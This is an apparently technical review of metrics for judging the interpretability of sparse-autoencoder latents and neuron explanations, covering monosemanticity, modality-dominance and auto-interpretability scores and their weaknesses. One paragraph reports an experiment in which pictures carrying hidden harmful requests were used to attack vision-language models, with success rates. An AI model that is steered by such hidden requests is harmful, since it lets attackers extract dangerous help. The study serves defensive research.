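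The MonoSemanticity score also depends on the encoder used to compare the images. Some encoders are anisotropic, meaning that their embeddings cluster around a common direction, so any two images have fairly similar embeddings. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured anisotropy in three models using Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model that combines images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3, which is trained on images alone. When they used these models as encoders to score the same SAEs, CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

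A latent that fires on random images will score close to the encoder's average similarity, b. As an illustration, we can rescale a score s so that this baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

A latent that scores 0.55 under CLIP then has a corrected score of (0.55 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.06, and one that scores 0.30 under DINOv3 has a corrected score of (0.30 − 0.07)/0.93 = 0.25. The second latent's images stand out more from a random selection, even though its published score is lower.

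The same correction helps with the results from Pach and colleagues. They scored each unit with two encoders, DINOv2 (an earlier version of DINOv3) and a smaller CLIP model. The table uses the last layer of their main CLIP model and an SAE with four times as many latents as the layer has neurons. Because the original neurons are active on nearly everything, their average score is a reasonable estimate of b.

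| Units | Score with DINOv2 | Score with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| SAE latents | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SAE latents, corrected | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Without the correction, the latents seem 17 times as monosemantic as the neurons when measured with one encoder, but only 1.3 times when measured with the other. With the correction, the two encoders give roughly the same results for the latents.

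The correction never changes the order of units scored with one encoder, and the order matters less anyway. Scores from the two encoders matched the human workers' judgments about equally often, but a gap of the same size means different things for each encoder. When two units' scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, the workers chose the higher-scoring unit 66 percent of the time if the scores came from DINOv2 and 81 percent if they came from CLIP. CLIP's scores range only from about 0.5 for random images to 1 for identical ones, so a small gap represents a larger difference.

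### Overlap among active latents

Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it, where "active" means above the latent's own average activation in the training data. To score a latent, they take pairs of images on which it is active and divide the number of latents that both images activate by the number that either image activates:

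overlap = |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / |Bₙ ∪ Bₘ|

Bₙ and Bₘ are the two images' sets of active latents. The latent's Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average overlap over up to 1,000 random pairs of images. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features. Tversky's general formula can weight the two images' distinctive features differently, but this score gives both a weight of 1.

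Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of their three models, varying the design, the width and the number of latents allowed to be active (K). They compared the latents' overlap scores with the latents' MonoSemanticity scores within each SAE, using the base model as the encoder. The rank correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs for DINOv3. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Agreement was therefore strongest for DINOv3, the model with the lowest anisotropy, as one would expect if anisotropy distorts the MonoSemanticity score.

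In one case, the overlap score and the MonoSemanticity score ranked two DINOv3 latents in opposite orders. The first latent's top images mixed islands and musical instruments, while the second's mixed animals, textures, boats and food. The overlap score was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second. Neither latent has a single obvious concept, but the second is messier, and only the overlap score ranked it lower.

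Latents with higher overlap scores also tended to have less varied embeddings among the images that activated them, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.94. This is not very independent support, though Filus and Pokuciński treat it as such, because the MonoSemanticity score also measures how similar embeddings are. The overlap score depends on the base model's geometry too. An SAE computes its latents from the base model's activations, so images that the base model represents similarly will tend to share active latents.

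The overlap score has a nonzero baseline because any two images in the calculation share at least the latent being scored. This shared latent raises the score more when fewer latents are active. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, if each image's other active latents are random, the average overlap is about 0.05 with 10 active latents per image and about 0.02 with 64. Filus and Pokuciński found that one of their two SAE designs scored much higher at K = 10 than at larger values of K, and this baseline could explain part of the difference.

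### One concept in many contexts

The overlap score assumes that a latent for one concept fires in similar surroundings. The paper's example is a latent for bird wings, which would often fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers. But many concepts appear in varied surroundings. The next table shows three invented latents in an SAE where every image has ten active latents.

| What the latent fires on | Latents shared by two such images | Average overlap |
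|---|---|---|
| Red things of every kind | 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| Tennis scenes | 6 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Tennis scenes and aquariums, equally often | 6 for two similar scenes, 1 for a mixed pair | 0.24 |

The latent for red represents one clear concept but gets the lowest score, since a fire engine, an apple and a sunset have little else in common. The latent for tennis and aquariums is polysemantic but scores more than four times as high. The MonoSemanticity score has a similar weakness because the encoder compares whole pictures. A latent for deception in a language model might also score low on any measure of this kind if it fired in business emails, detective stories and poker games.

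Context can also make a latent look more specific than it is. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the latent that best matched the label "sports ball" in a collection of everyday photographs. The four images that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. They suspect that the latent mixes the ball with the wider context of tennis. You can't tell from a high overlap score whether the latent responds to the ball or the context, because tennis pictures share many other latents in both cases.

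Filus and Pokuciński accept part of this limitation. They recommend the score mainly for natural images, where concepts tend to appear in a consistent context, and describe it as an aid to estimation.

### Does a higher score predict easier removal?

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict how easily one can remove a concept from an SAE's output. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier to identify the 100 Mini-ImageNet classes from the latents. They then zeroed the latents with the largest weights for one class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. If a class depends on a few dedicated latents, zeroing them should greatly reduce accuracy on that class.

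For each model, the table gives the correlation across its 18 SAEs between an SAE's average score and this drop in accuracy. The first number in each cell is for the overlap score and the second is for the MonoSemanticity score.

| Base model | 1 latent removed | 4 latents removed | 32 latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.16 / 0.00 |
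| BLIP2 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.58 |

Both scores did well when few latents were removed. The overlap score was better for CLIP, the most anisotropic encoder, and the MonoSemanticity score was slightly better for DINOv3. With only 18 SAEs, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.78 is about 0.5 to 0.9, so small differences between correlations mean little. Neither correlation for CLIP with 32 latents removed was statistically significant.

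Sparsity could produce much of this pattern. SAEs with a small K tended to have higher overlap scores, and removing a single latent from them also tended to do more damage because each image had fewer active latents. Comparing SAEs with the same K would separate the two explanations, but there are only six SAEs for each of the three values of K. The test also uses averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the highest-scoring latents within an SAE are the ones whose removal matters. It measures damage to a classifier that takes the latents as input, so it doesn't show whether the base model uses them.

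### Trained and untrained SAEs

If a score measures something that an SAE has learned, it should fall when the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues checked this with CLIP activations for two sets of photographs, CUB (birds, labeled for 312 attributes such as bill shape) and COCO (everyday scenes, labeled for 80 kinds of object). They compared trained SAEs of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, against an SAE with random weights and against purely random activations.

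Besides the two monosemanticity scores, they tested CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the original activations stay close together in the latents. They also tested their own matching score. For each labeled concept, it finds the latent, or group of up to three latents, whose firing best fits the labels, and computes the F1 score.

| Score | Trained SAEs compared with the two controls |
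|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | Little difference on birds or everyday scenes |
| FMS | Little difference on birds, a clear difference on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Higher than random activations, but lower than the untrained SAE |
| Matching score | Clearly higher than both controls on both collections |

A separate test with edited pairs of images also distinguished trained SAEs from the controls. Random projections tend to preserve the distances between points, which may explain CKNNA's odd result.

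The failure of the MonoSemanticity score is harder to explain. An untrained latent can still fire on similar images, because even a random direction picks out activations that point the same way. That would help explain the result for the untrained SAE but not for random activations, which have no connection to the images. Another possible cause is that Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all latents, so a few hundred coherent latents could have had little effect among thousands of mediocre ones. They acknowledge that the score's designers did not intend it to measure a whole SAE. The choice of images may matter too, because every CUB picture shows a bird and an encoder will therefore give even a random set of them fairly similar representations.

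This result is compatible with the human study, in which workers compared individual units and reliably agreed with the score only when the two units' scores were far apart. The score can therefore help a researcher choose the more coherent of two latents, but its average over a dictionary is little help in judging whether training accomplished anything. Pach and colleagues compared their trained latents with the model's original neurons, which differ from SAE latents in sparsity as well as in training. An untrained SAE with the same number of active latents is a better control because it keeps the sparsity fixed.

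## Scores for dominance

"Dominance" refers to two different shares. In models that handle both images and text, it is the share of a unit's activity that comes from one modality (images or text). In work on SAEs, it can also be the share of all activation on an input that comes from one latent. A latent that fires weakly and only on photographs is completely dominated by images but makes up little of the total activation.

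### The Modality Dominance Score

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, asked whether each position in the list responds more to pictures or to captions. For each of about 10,000 matching pairs, they divided the size of a unit's activation on the image by the sum of its sizes on the image and the caption. The Modality Dominance Score is the average of these ratios:

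R = average of |a_image| / (|a_image| + |a_text|)

A unit that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. Yan and colleagues classified units scoring above μ + σ as image-dominant, those below μ − σ as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal, where μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation.

These labels depend on how the other units score. If the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a unit that scores 0.54 is labeled text-dominant even though it responds more strongly to images. This could easily happen in CLIP, where the scores were skewed towards images.

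To check the labels, Yan and colleagues removed each group from a larger CLIP model and trained simple classifiers on what was left. Removing the image-dominant units lowered accuracy on images from 77.6 to 75.0 percent, compared with 75.7 percent when they removed the same number of random units. Removing the text-dominant units lowered accuracy on text from 71.3 to 68.3 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for random units. Both differences from random removal are in the expected direction, but neither exceeds one percentage point.

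The sizes of the groups are also puzzling. Yan and colleagues call the cross-modal units the majority, but this test had 426 image-dominant units, 554 text-dominant ones and only 44 cross-modal ones. The stated cutoffs can't produce those numbers, because at most half of any set of scores can be one standard deviation or more below the mean, and 554 is more than half of 1,024. The test must have used some other rule, or a mean and standard deviation from other data.

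Another experiment gives the labels more support. Yan and colleagues took harmless-looking pictures with a harmful request hidden in them, and adjusted each picture so that chosen units matched those of a benign picture. The attacks succeeded 73 percent of the time before the adjustment, 25 percent after matching text-dominant units, 35 percent after matching cross-modal units, 63 percent after matching image-dominant units, and 54 percent after matching a random selection of units. The text-dominant units apparently carried much of the request's meaning, even though the input was a picture.

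### A spectrum or two clusters

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, used a similar score but averaged the activations before dividing:

modality score = mean activation on images / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

In SAEs trained on each of four image-and-text models, including CLIP, the latents' scores formed two clusters, near 0 and near 1, with fewer latents around 0.5. Weighting each latent by its "energy", or mean activation, made the clusters much sharper. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, described CLIP's units as a spectrum.

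The two formulas can disagree about the same unit. They also share a blind spot, as three invented latents show:

| When the latent is active | Average of ratios | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|
| At strength 1 on both the image and the caption of every pair | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At strength 1 on the image alone in half the pairs, and on the caption alone in the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At strength 10 on the image alone in one pair in ten, and at strength 1 on the caption alone in the rest | 0.10 | 0.53 |

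The second latent gets the same score as the first on both formulas, although only the first responds to a picture and its caption together. A researcher could tell the two apart by also reporting how often each latent fires on both members of a pair. The third latent looks text-dominant if every pair counts equally, but looks balanced if strong activations count more.

The choice of units probably explains more of the disagreement than the formula does. CLIP's own units are rarely inactive, so to score 0.9, a unit would have to respond about nine times as strongly to images as to text in a typical pair. SAE latents are sparse, so they can easily score 0 or 1.

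The SAE's cutoff can also exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a latent's value before the cutoff is typically 1.0 for images and 0.8 for text, which would give a score of 0.56. If the cutoff is 0.9, the latent fires only for images and scores 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect. They found many latents that fired for one modality even though their directions separated images from text poorly.

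Yan and colleagues also scored an SAE trained on CLIP, and found its distribution the most balanced of the four methods they compared. Two clusters of equal size would also be balanced, so this result doesn't rule them out. Averaging ratios is also awkward for sparse latents, because the ratio is 0/0 whenever a latent is inactive on both the image and the caption. A latent that fires only on images, in 3 percent of pairs, scores 1 if the inactive pairs are left out, but about 0.52 if each of them counts as 0.5.

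The SAE's training data also matter. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the mix from five images per text to five texts per image, and the number of image and text latents shifted accordingly. The latents with the most energy changed little, so a histogram weighted by energy depends less on the mix than an unweighted one.

Weighting also changes which latents the histogram describes. In an SAE trained on SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 latents had about 99 percent of the energy, so the weighted histogram describes almost only that eighth of the dictionary. It does, however, rule out rare latents as the cause of the two clusters. A latent that fires only once in the test data must score 0 or 1, so rare latents could have produced the clusters by chance. In that case, weighting by energy would have weakened the clusters, but it sharpened them.

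### One concept with two directions

A latent that fires only on images may still represent something that the model also represents for text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from the same models. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the image latent and the text latent that best identified it, then compared the two decoder directions. The average cosine distance was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

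Two SAEs trained separately on the same kind of data will still differ somewhat. Lee and colleagues checked for this and found that image and text latents were farther apart than matched latents from two image SAEs or two text SAEs.

This can lead an SAE to split a concept into two latents. If a single latent has to represent two directions 61 degrees apart, the best direction for it is halfway between them, which loses about a quarter of the squared length of each, whereas two latents lose nothing. Lee and colleagues proved that, when features are very sparse and the dictionary has enough room, giving each direction its own latent minimizes the reconstruction error. On this account, a high modality score can reflect how the SAE divides up a concept, so it is weak evidence that the concept belongs to one modality.

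In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) attribute more of the problem to how SAEs are trained. They proved that any fully split dictionary can be extended into one in which matching images and captions share active latents. However, the proof allows an extra dictionary entry for each image-caption pair, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size could do the same.

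Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained an SAE with a penalty that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same latents, while masking random latents for both. They then classified CIFAR-10 images by comparing each image's latents with those of the class names. Accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 66 percent for an ordinary SAE and 92 percent for CLIP itself. A split dictionary therefore loses a good deal of the link between images and words, and different training can restore much of it.

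Papadimitriou and colleagues measured the links between latents instead. Their Bridge Score for two latents is the cosine similarity of their directions multiplied by how strongly they fire together, one on images and the other on the matching captions. For example, the score linked an image latent for surfboards to a group of text latents for related descriptions. Because it is computed for a pair of latents, it can reveal a concept that has been split between them.

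### Monosemanticity across modalities

Kaushik and colleagues also extended the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's images are, to compare images with text. The calculation takes every image i and every text j that activate the latent, whether or not they belong together, and averages their similarity:

MMS = Σ |aᵢbⱼ| sᵢⱼ / Σ |aᵢbⱼ|

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, bⱼ is its activation on text j, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between that image and text according to a separate encoder. If the latent never fires on any image, or never fires on any text, there is nothing to average and the score is set to zero.

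A zero therefore doesn't mean that the latent is incoherent. If an SAE has one latent for pictures of jets and another for the word "jet", both score zero, even if each fires only on its own concept. The score can also jump after a single firing. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 pictures of dogs and no text, so its score is zero. If it then fires weakly on one caption about a dog, its score becomes the average similarity between that caption and the pictures, as if it responded to both modalities equally often.

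An average over a dictionary combines how many latents are shared with how coherent they are. A dictionary in which 20 percent of latents are shared and score 0.5 has the same average, 0.10, as one in which 50 percent are shared and score 0.2.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) used the score to compare other SAEs with its own design, which reserves some latents for images, some for text and some for both. Across three models and four designs, the average score ranged from 0.14 to 0.24 for images against text, and from 0.46 to 0.70 within one modality. Part of this difference probably comes from the encoder. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that CLIP places two images, or two texts, closer together than an image and a text, so even a perfectly shared latent would score lower across modalities.

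Liang and colleagues averaged the score over only the shared latents for their own design, but over the whole dictionary for the other designs. This favors their design because single-modality latents score zero. Their design still came first in a comparison with matched budgets.

### A latent's share of the activation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use dominance in the other sense. A latent's dominance on an input x is its activation divided by the sum over all latents:

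ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

A latent's mean dominance is its share of the activation, averaged over many tokens. The shares are very uneven. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30 percent.

An unweighted average over latents can hide problems in the dominant ones. Suppose 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents supply half of all activation and each score 0.5 for interpretability, while the rest score 0.9. The unweighted average is 0.896. Weighting each latent by its share of activation lowers the average to 0.70.

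Zhang and Wang's method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), tests latents from across the whole range of dominance:

1. Rank the latents by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups, and sample 20 from each.
2. Show a language model the 20 passages that activate a latent most, and have it write a short explanation.
3. Take three new passages, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ask a language model to rank them using only the explanation.
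4. Repeat this for 20 sets of passages. The latent's score is the share of sets ranked in exactly the right order.

There are six possible orders, so random guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. The ranking tests whether the explanation predicts how strongly a latent fires, which a yes-or-no question about firing can miss. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on 80 artificial features by swapping high and medium activations in the explanation. DAME scored the correct explanation above the swapped one for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

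In their step-by-step account, Zhang and Wang label the passages A, B and C, always give A, B, C as the correct order, and do not mention shuffling. If the passages were always printed in that order, a model that tends to answer in the printed order would beat the chance rate of 17 percent without using the explanation. This would inflate the scores of all four groups and narrow the differences between them.

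DAME also leaves out latents that fire in fewer than 80 passages. A typical run used 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, so a latent had to fire in at least 5 percent of them. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 100 active per token, a latent with average activity would fire in about 2.4 percent of passages. The "least dominant" group may therefore consist of unusually active latents.

### How large is the difference?

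Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled more than 28,000 latents. On average, the most dominant quarter of latents ranked 61.8 percent of the sets correctly, compared with 64.1 percent for the other three quarters. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65.2 percent of the SAEs. If dominance made no difference, the expected figure would be 50 percent.

The average difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸), but it is small, at about one extra mistake in every 43 rankings. The standardized effect size of 0.28 is also small by the usual conventions. The difference is too small to detect reliably in a single SAE, because with 400 rankings for the dominant latents and 1,200 for the others, its standard error from sampling alone is about 2.8 points.

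The average also covers large differences between SAE architectures, which vary mainly in how they decide which latents stay active:

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter | Other quarters | Difference in points | Median active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 | 100 |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 | 292 |
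| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

The last two showed no significant effect. Zhang and Wang suggest that so many latents were active in these SAEs that none could dominate, and the table fits this, since the deficit mostly shrinks as more latents are active. In a test with artificial data and better-controlled sparsity, the deficit was significant in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs but in only 3 of 15 Gated ones, so the explanation works well for JumpReLU and less well for Gated. The deficit also varied with the base model. It was 6.3 points in one set of SAEs for the Pythia language model, while in SAEs for GPT-2 Small the dominant latents did better by 2.7 points.

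A lower DAME score means that a short explanation predicts a latent less well, which could happen even if the latent represents a single concept, because some concepts are hard to describe briefly. Frequent latents might also score lower because 20 passages cover a smaller part of their activity. The average deficit remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired about equally often, allowed longer explanations, or used a second language model as explainer and judge.

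The artificial data provide evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Zhang and Wang built activations from 128 known concepts, trained 105 SAEs on them, and measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second best. In 71 of the SAEs, this margin was significantly smaller for the most dominant quarter of latents. Dominant latents do seem to mix concepts somewhat more often, at least in sparse SAEs, but for most latents, dominance makes little difference to how easy they are to explain.

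### Activation share and effect on the output

Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as "those contributing most to model computation", but activation share doesn't measure this. A latent's contribution to the reconstruction also depends on the length of its decoder direction. In a standard ReLU SAE, one can make a latent's activations ten times larger and its decoder direction ten times shorter without changing the reconstruction. A latent that supplied 10 percent of the activation on an input would then supply 53 percent. Fixing all decoder directions at the same length removes this ambiguity.

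A latent with a large activation can have little effect on the output, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. Suppose one latent has an activation of 8 and raises the next word's score by 0.01 per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 2 and raises it by 1 per unit. The first supplies 80 percent of their combined activation but about 4 percent of their combined effect. Activation was a similarly poor guide to importance in the sentiment network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied.

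Zhang and Wang acknowledge that meeting their criteria isn't enough for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use a latent in a given context. Their dominance ranking shows which latents make up the largest share of an SAE's description of an input, and these may not be the ones that most affect the model's answer.

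## Automatic ratings of feature explanations

Zhang and Wang's ranking test is one version of a method that has become standard for SAE latents. One language model writes an explanation of a unit, and a second model uses it to predict where the unit fires. The accuracy of these predictions is the unit's auto-interpretability score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2. It has five steps:

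1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the unit's activations.
2. Choose some passages on which the unit fires.
3. Show them to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short explanation.
4. Give the explanation to another language model, the judge, which predicts where the unit fires in passages that the explainer did not see.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations and compute a score.

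In its announcement of the work, which has the same title, OpenAI reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of a perfect 1.

### Four kinds of score

Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation, in which the judge predicts the unit's activation at every token. This takes a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues introduced several tests that take less, including detection and fuzzing, in which the judge answers only yes-or-no questions. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) added purity in *FADE*, a set of four tests for explanations.

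| Score | What the judge does | How the score is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Decides whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones on which the unit fires | Share of correct answers |
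| Purity | Rates how clearly a passage expresses the explained concept | Average precision of the unit's activation as a detector of the concept |

Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation different scores. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in legal contracts, and its explanation is "the word 'the'". The judge will do well at fuzzing, because it can easily tell a marked "the" from a marked "tax" or "blue", but badly at detection, because almost every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

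To compute average precision, we sort the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each passage that contains the concept, we note what share of the passages so far contain it, and then we average these shares. If the sorted passages go yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the purity is 0.83. As a formula,

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

where pⱼ is the positive predictive value and rⱼ the sensitivity when the threshold admits the top j passages.

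Before this calculation, Puri and colleagues discard the passages that the judge rated as expressing the concept only partially. As a result, a latent explained as "dogs" that also fires on wolves may look purer if the judge rates the wolf passages as partial. Partial passages are also the hardest to rate. One judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 45 percent of those that GPT-4o rated as partial.

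For 100,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost about $590 and fuzzing about $680 with the same judge. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the judge gives its predictions. The two cheaper tests matched human ratings of 81 explanations about as well as simulation or better, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

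### What the chosen examples leave out

Researchers usually give explainers and judges short passages. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens and expected to miss latents that depend on longer contexts. The explainer also gets only a few dozen of the passages on which a latent fires, so the explanation depends on how the researcher picked them.

Many researchers pick the passages with the strongest activations, which can be misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, in which a neuron appears to encode one simple concept but does something more complex. The strongest activations are also a small minority. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weaker activations made up more than 98 percent of the total for the latents they studied and were much noisier.

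Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing 40 passages for the explainer. Explanations based on the strongest activations were concise and specific. They helped the judge reject passages on which the latent was inactive, but missed many of the weaker activations. Explanations based on passages from the whole range of activations covered more of the weaker ones, but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

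A test that uses only the strongest activations would hide this trade-off, because the narrow explanation would score well. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by testing each explanation on 100 passages where the latent did not fire and 100 where it did, with ten from each tenth of its activation range.

### Rare latents and balanced tests

A test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages doesn't reflect how rarely a latent fires. A judge that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly scores 95 percent. But if the latent fires on one token in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the judge's positive predictions in ordinary text will be correct, just as a rare concept lowers a unit's positive predictive value.

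A hundred non-firing examples are too few to rule this out. A judge that makes no mistakes on them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, about 97 percent of its positive predictions for the same latent would be wrong, even if it found every firing. Researchers can weight the two kinds of example by how common they are in ordinary text, but the result will depend almost entirely on a false-alarm rate they have measured very roughly.

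Random non-firing passages are also easy to reject. A judge with the explanation "dogs" will correctly reject a passage about tax law, but that doesn't show whether the latent also ignores wolves and cats. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-firing examples needs more work.

### A common form for 18 scores

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that most published ways of testing an explanation have the same form. Each computes a score s(a, c) from two lists with one entry per input, where a contains the unit's activations and c records the degree to which the explained concept is present.

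Researchers choose the function of a and c, the source of the concept labels, the inputs, and whether each entry stands for a token, a pixel or a whole input. Simulation, for example, uses the correlation between a and c, where c contains a language model's predictions.

This makes it possible to compare the functions on the same data. The table completes the example of six animal pictures for a unit that fires on exactly the three pets.

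| Explanation | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only intersection over union scores the right explanation above all the others. The two sanity checks generalize this example. Deleting half of the concept's labels imitates an overly specific explanation, such as "dog", and doubling the labels at random imitates an overly broad one, such as "animal".

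Oikarinen and colleagues applied the checks to real units in image and language models, and to idealized units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units in every test. The next table gives the share of real units for which each score fell. Only the first five scores passed.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
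| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

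The result for balanced accuracy also applies to detection and fuzzing. When the latent fires on half the test passages, the share of correct answers equals balanced accuracy. These tests will therefore often fail to penalize overly broad explanations, at least for rare latents.

Two of the 18 scores gave mixed results. The score based on mutual information passed only with certain settings. The area under the precision-recall curve, computed with the roles of unit and label reversed, failed only when exactly half the inputs contained the concept.

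The checks change labels at random, but real explanations are usually too broad in a systematic way. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the second check with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. They consider passing the checks necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

### Why top-and-random sampling misleads

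Pearson correlation passes both checks on a random sample of inputs, but simulation usually uses a top-and-random sample, in which half the passages are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are chosen at random. This saves money, because a small random sample would rarely include a passage on which the unit fires.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Suppose each year appears in one passage in 1,000, the neuron always fires at the same strength, and the judge follows the explanation exactly. Across all the text, the correlation between the judge's predictions and the neuron's activity is then about 0.71 instead of 1, because the judge wrongly predicts that the neuron fires on "2001".

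Bills and colleagues used five top passages and five random ones for each neuron. The top passages all contain "2000", so the judge gets them right. The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001", and the chance of that is about 0.5 percent, so the correlation will be a perfect 1 in nearly every test. Even with 25 random passages, as Oikarinen and colleagues used, the chance of catching the mistake is only about 2.5 percent.

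An explanation that is far too broad can still get a high score this way. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, noticed during the original project that explanations were overly broad. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test on units with known concepts, top-and-random sampling reduced correlation's score from 0.88 to 0.66.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then counted how often the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for passages where the neuron fired and checked whether these fit the explanation. On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that fit their explanations, and 50 percent of their firings were on text that fit. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations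 paired with random neurons.

The explanations produced both false positives and false negatives. A neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but all these neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that any correlation is hard to detect.

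The audit was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. An explanation could do badly even if it was right about a neuron's strong responses, which is all that OpenAI claimed for a score of 0.8. The audit also gave rare and common words equal weight, so the neuron for "2000" would have a sensitivity of 50 percent even if "2001" hardly ever appeared in real text.

Puri and colleagues found a similar mismatch in more recent explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had lower average purity than the whole sample. One unit responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Its purity was high, presumably because few of the sampled passages mentioned any other kind of belt. The problem became visible only when a language model wrote new sentences about belts and the unit did not respond to them.

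### A bad explanation or a bad latent

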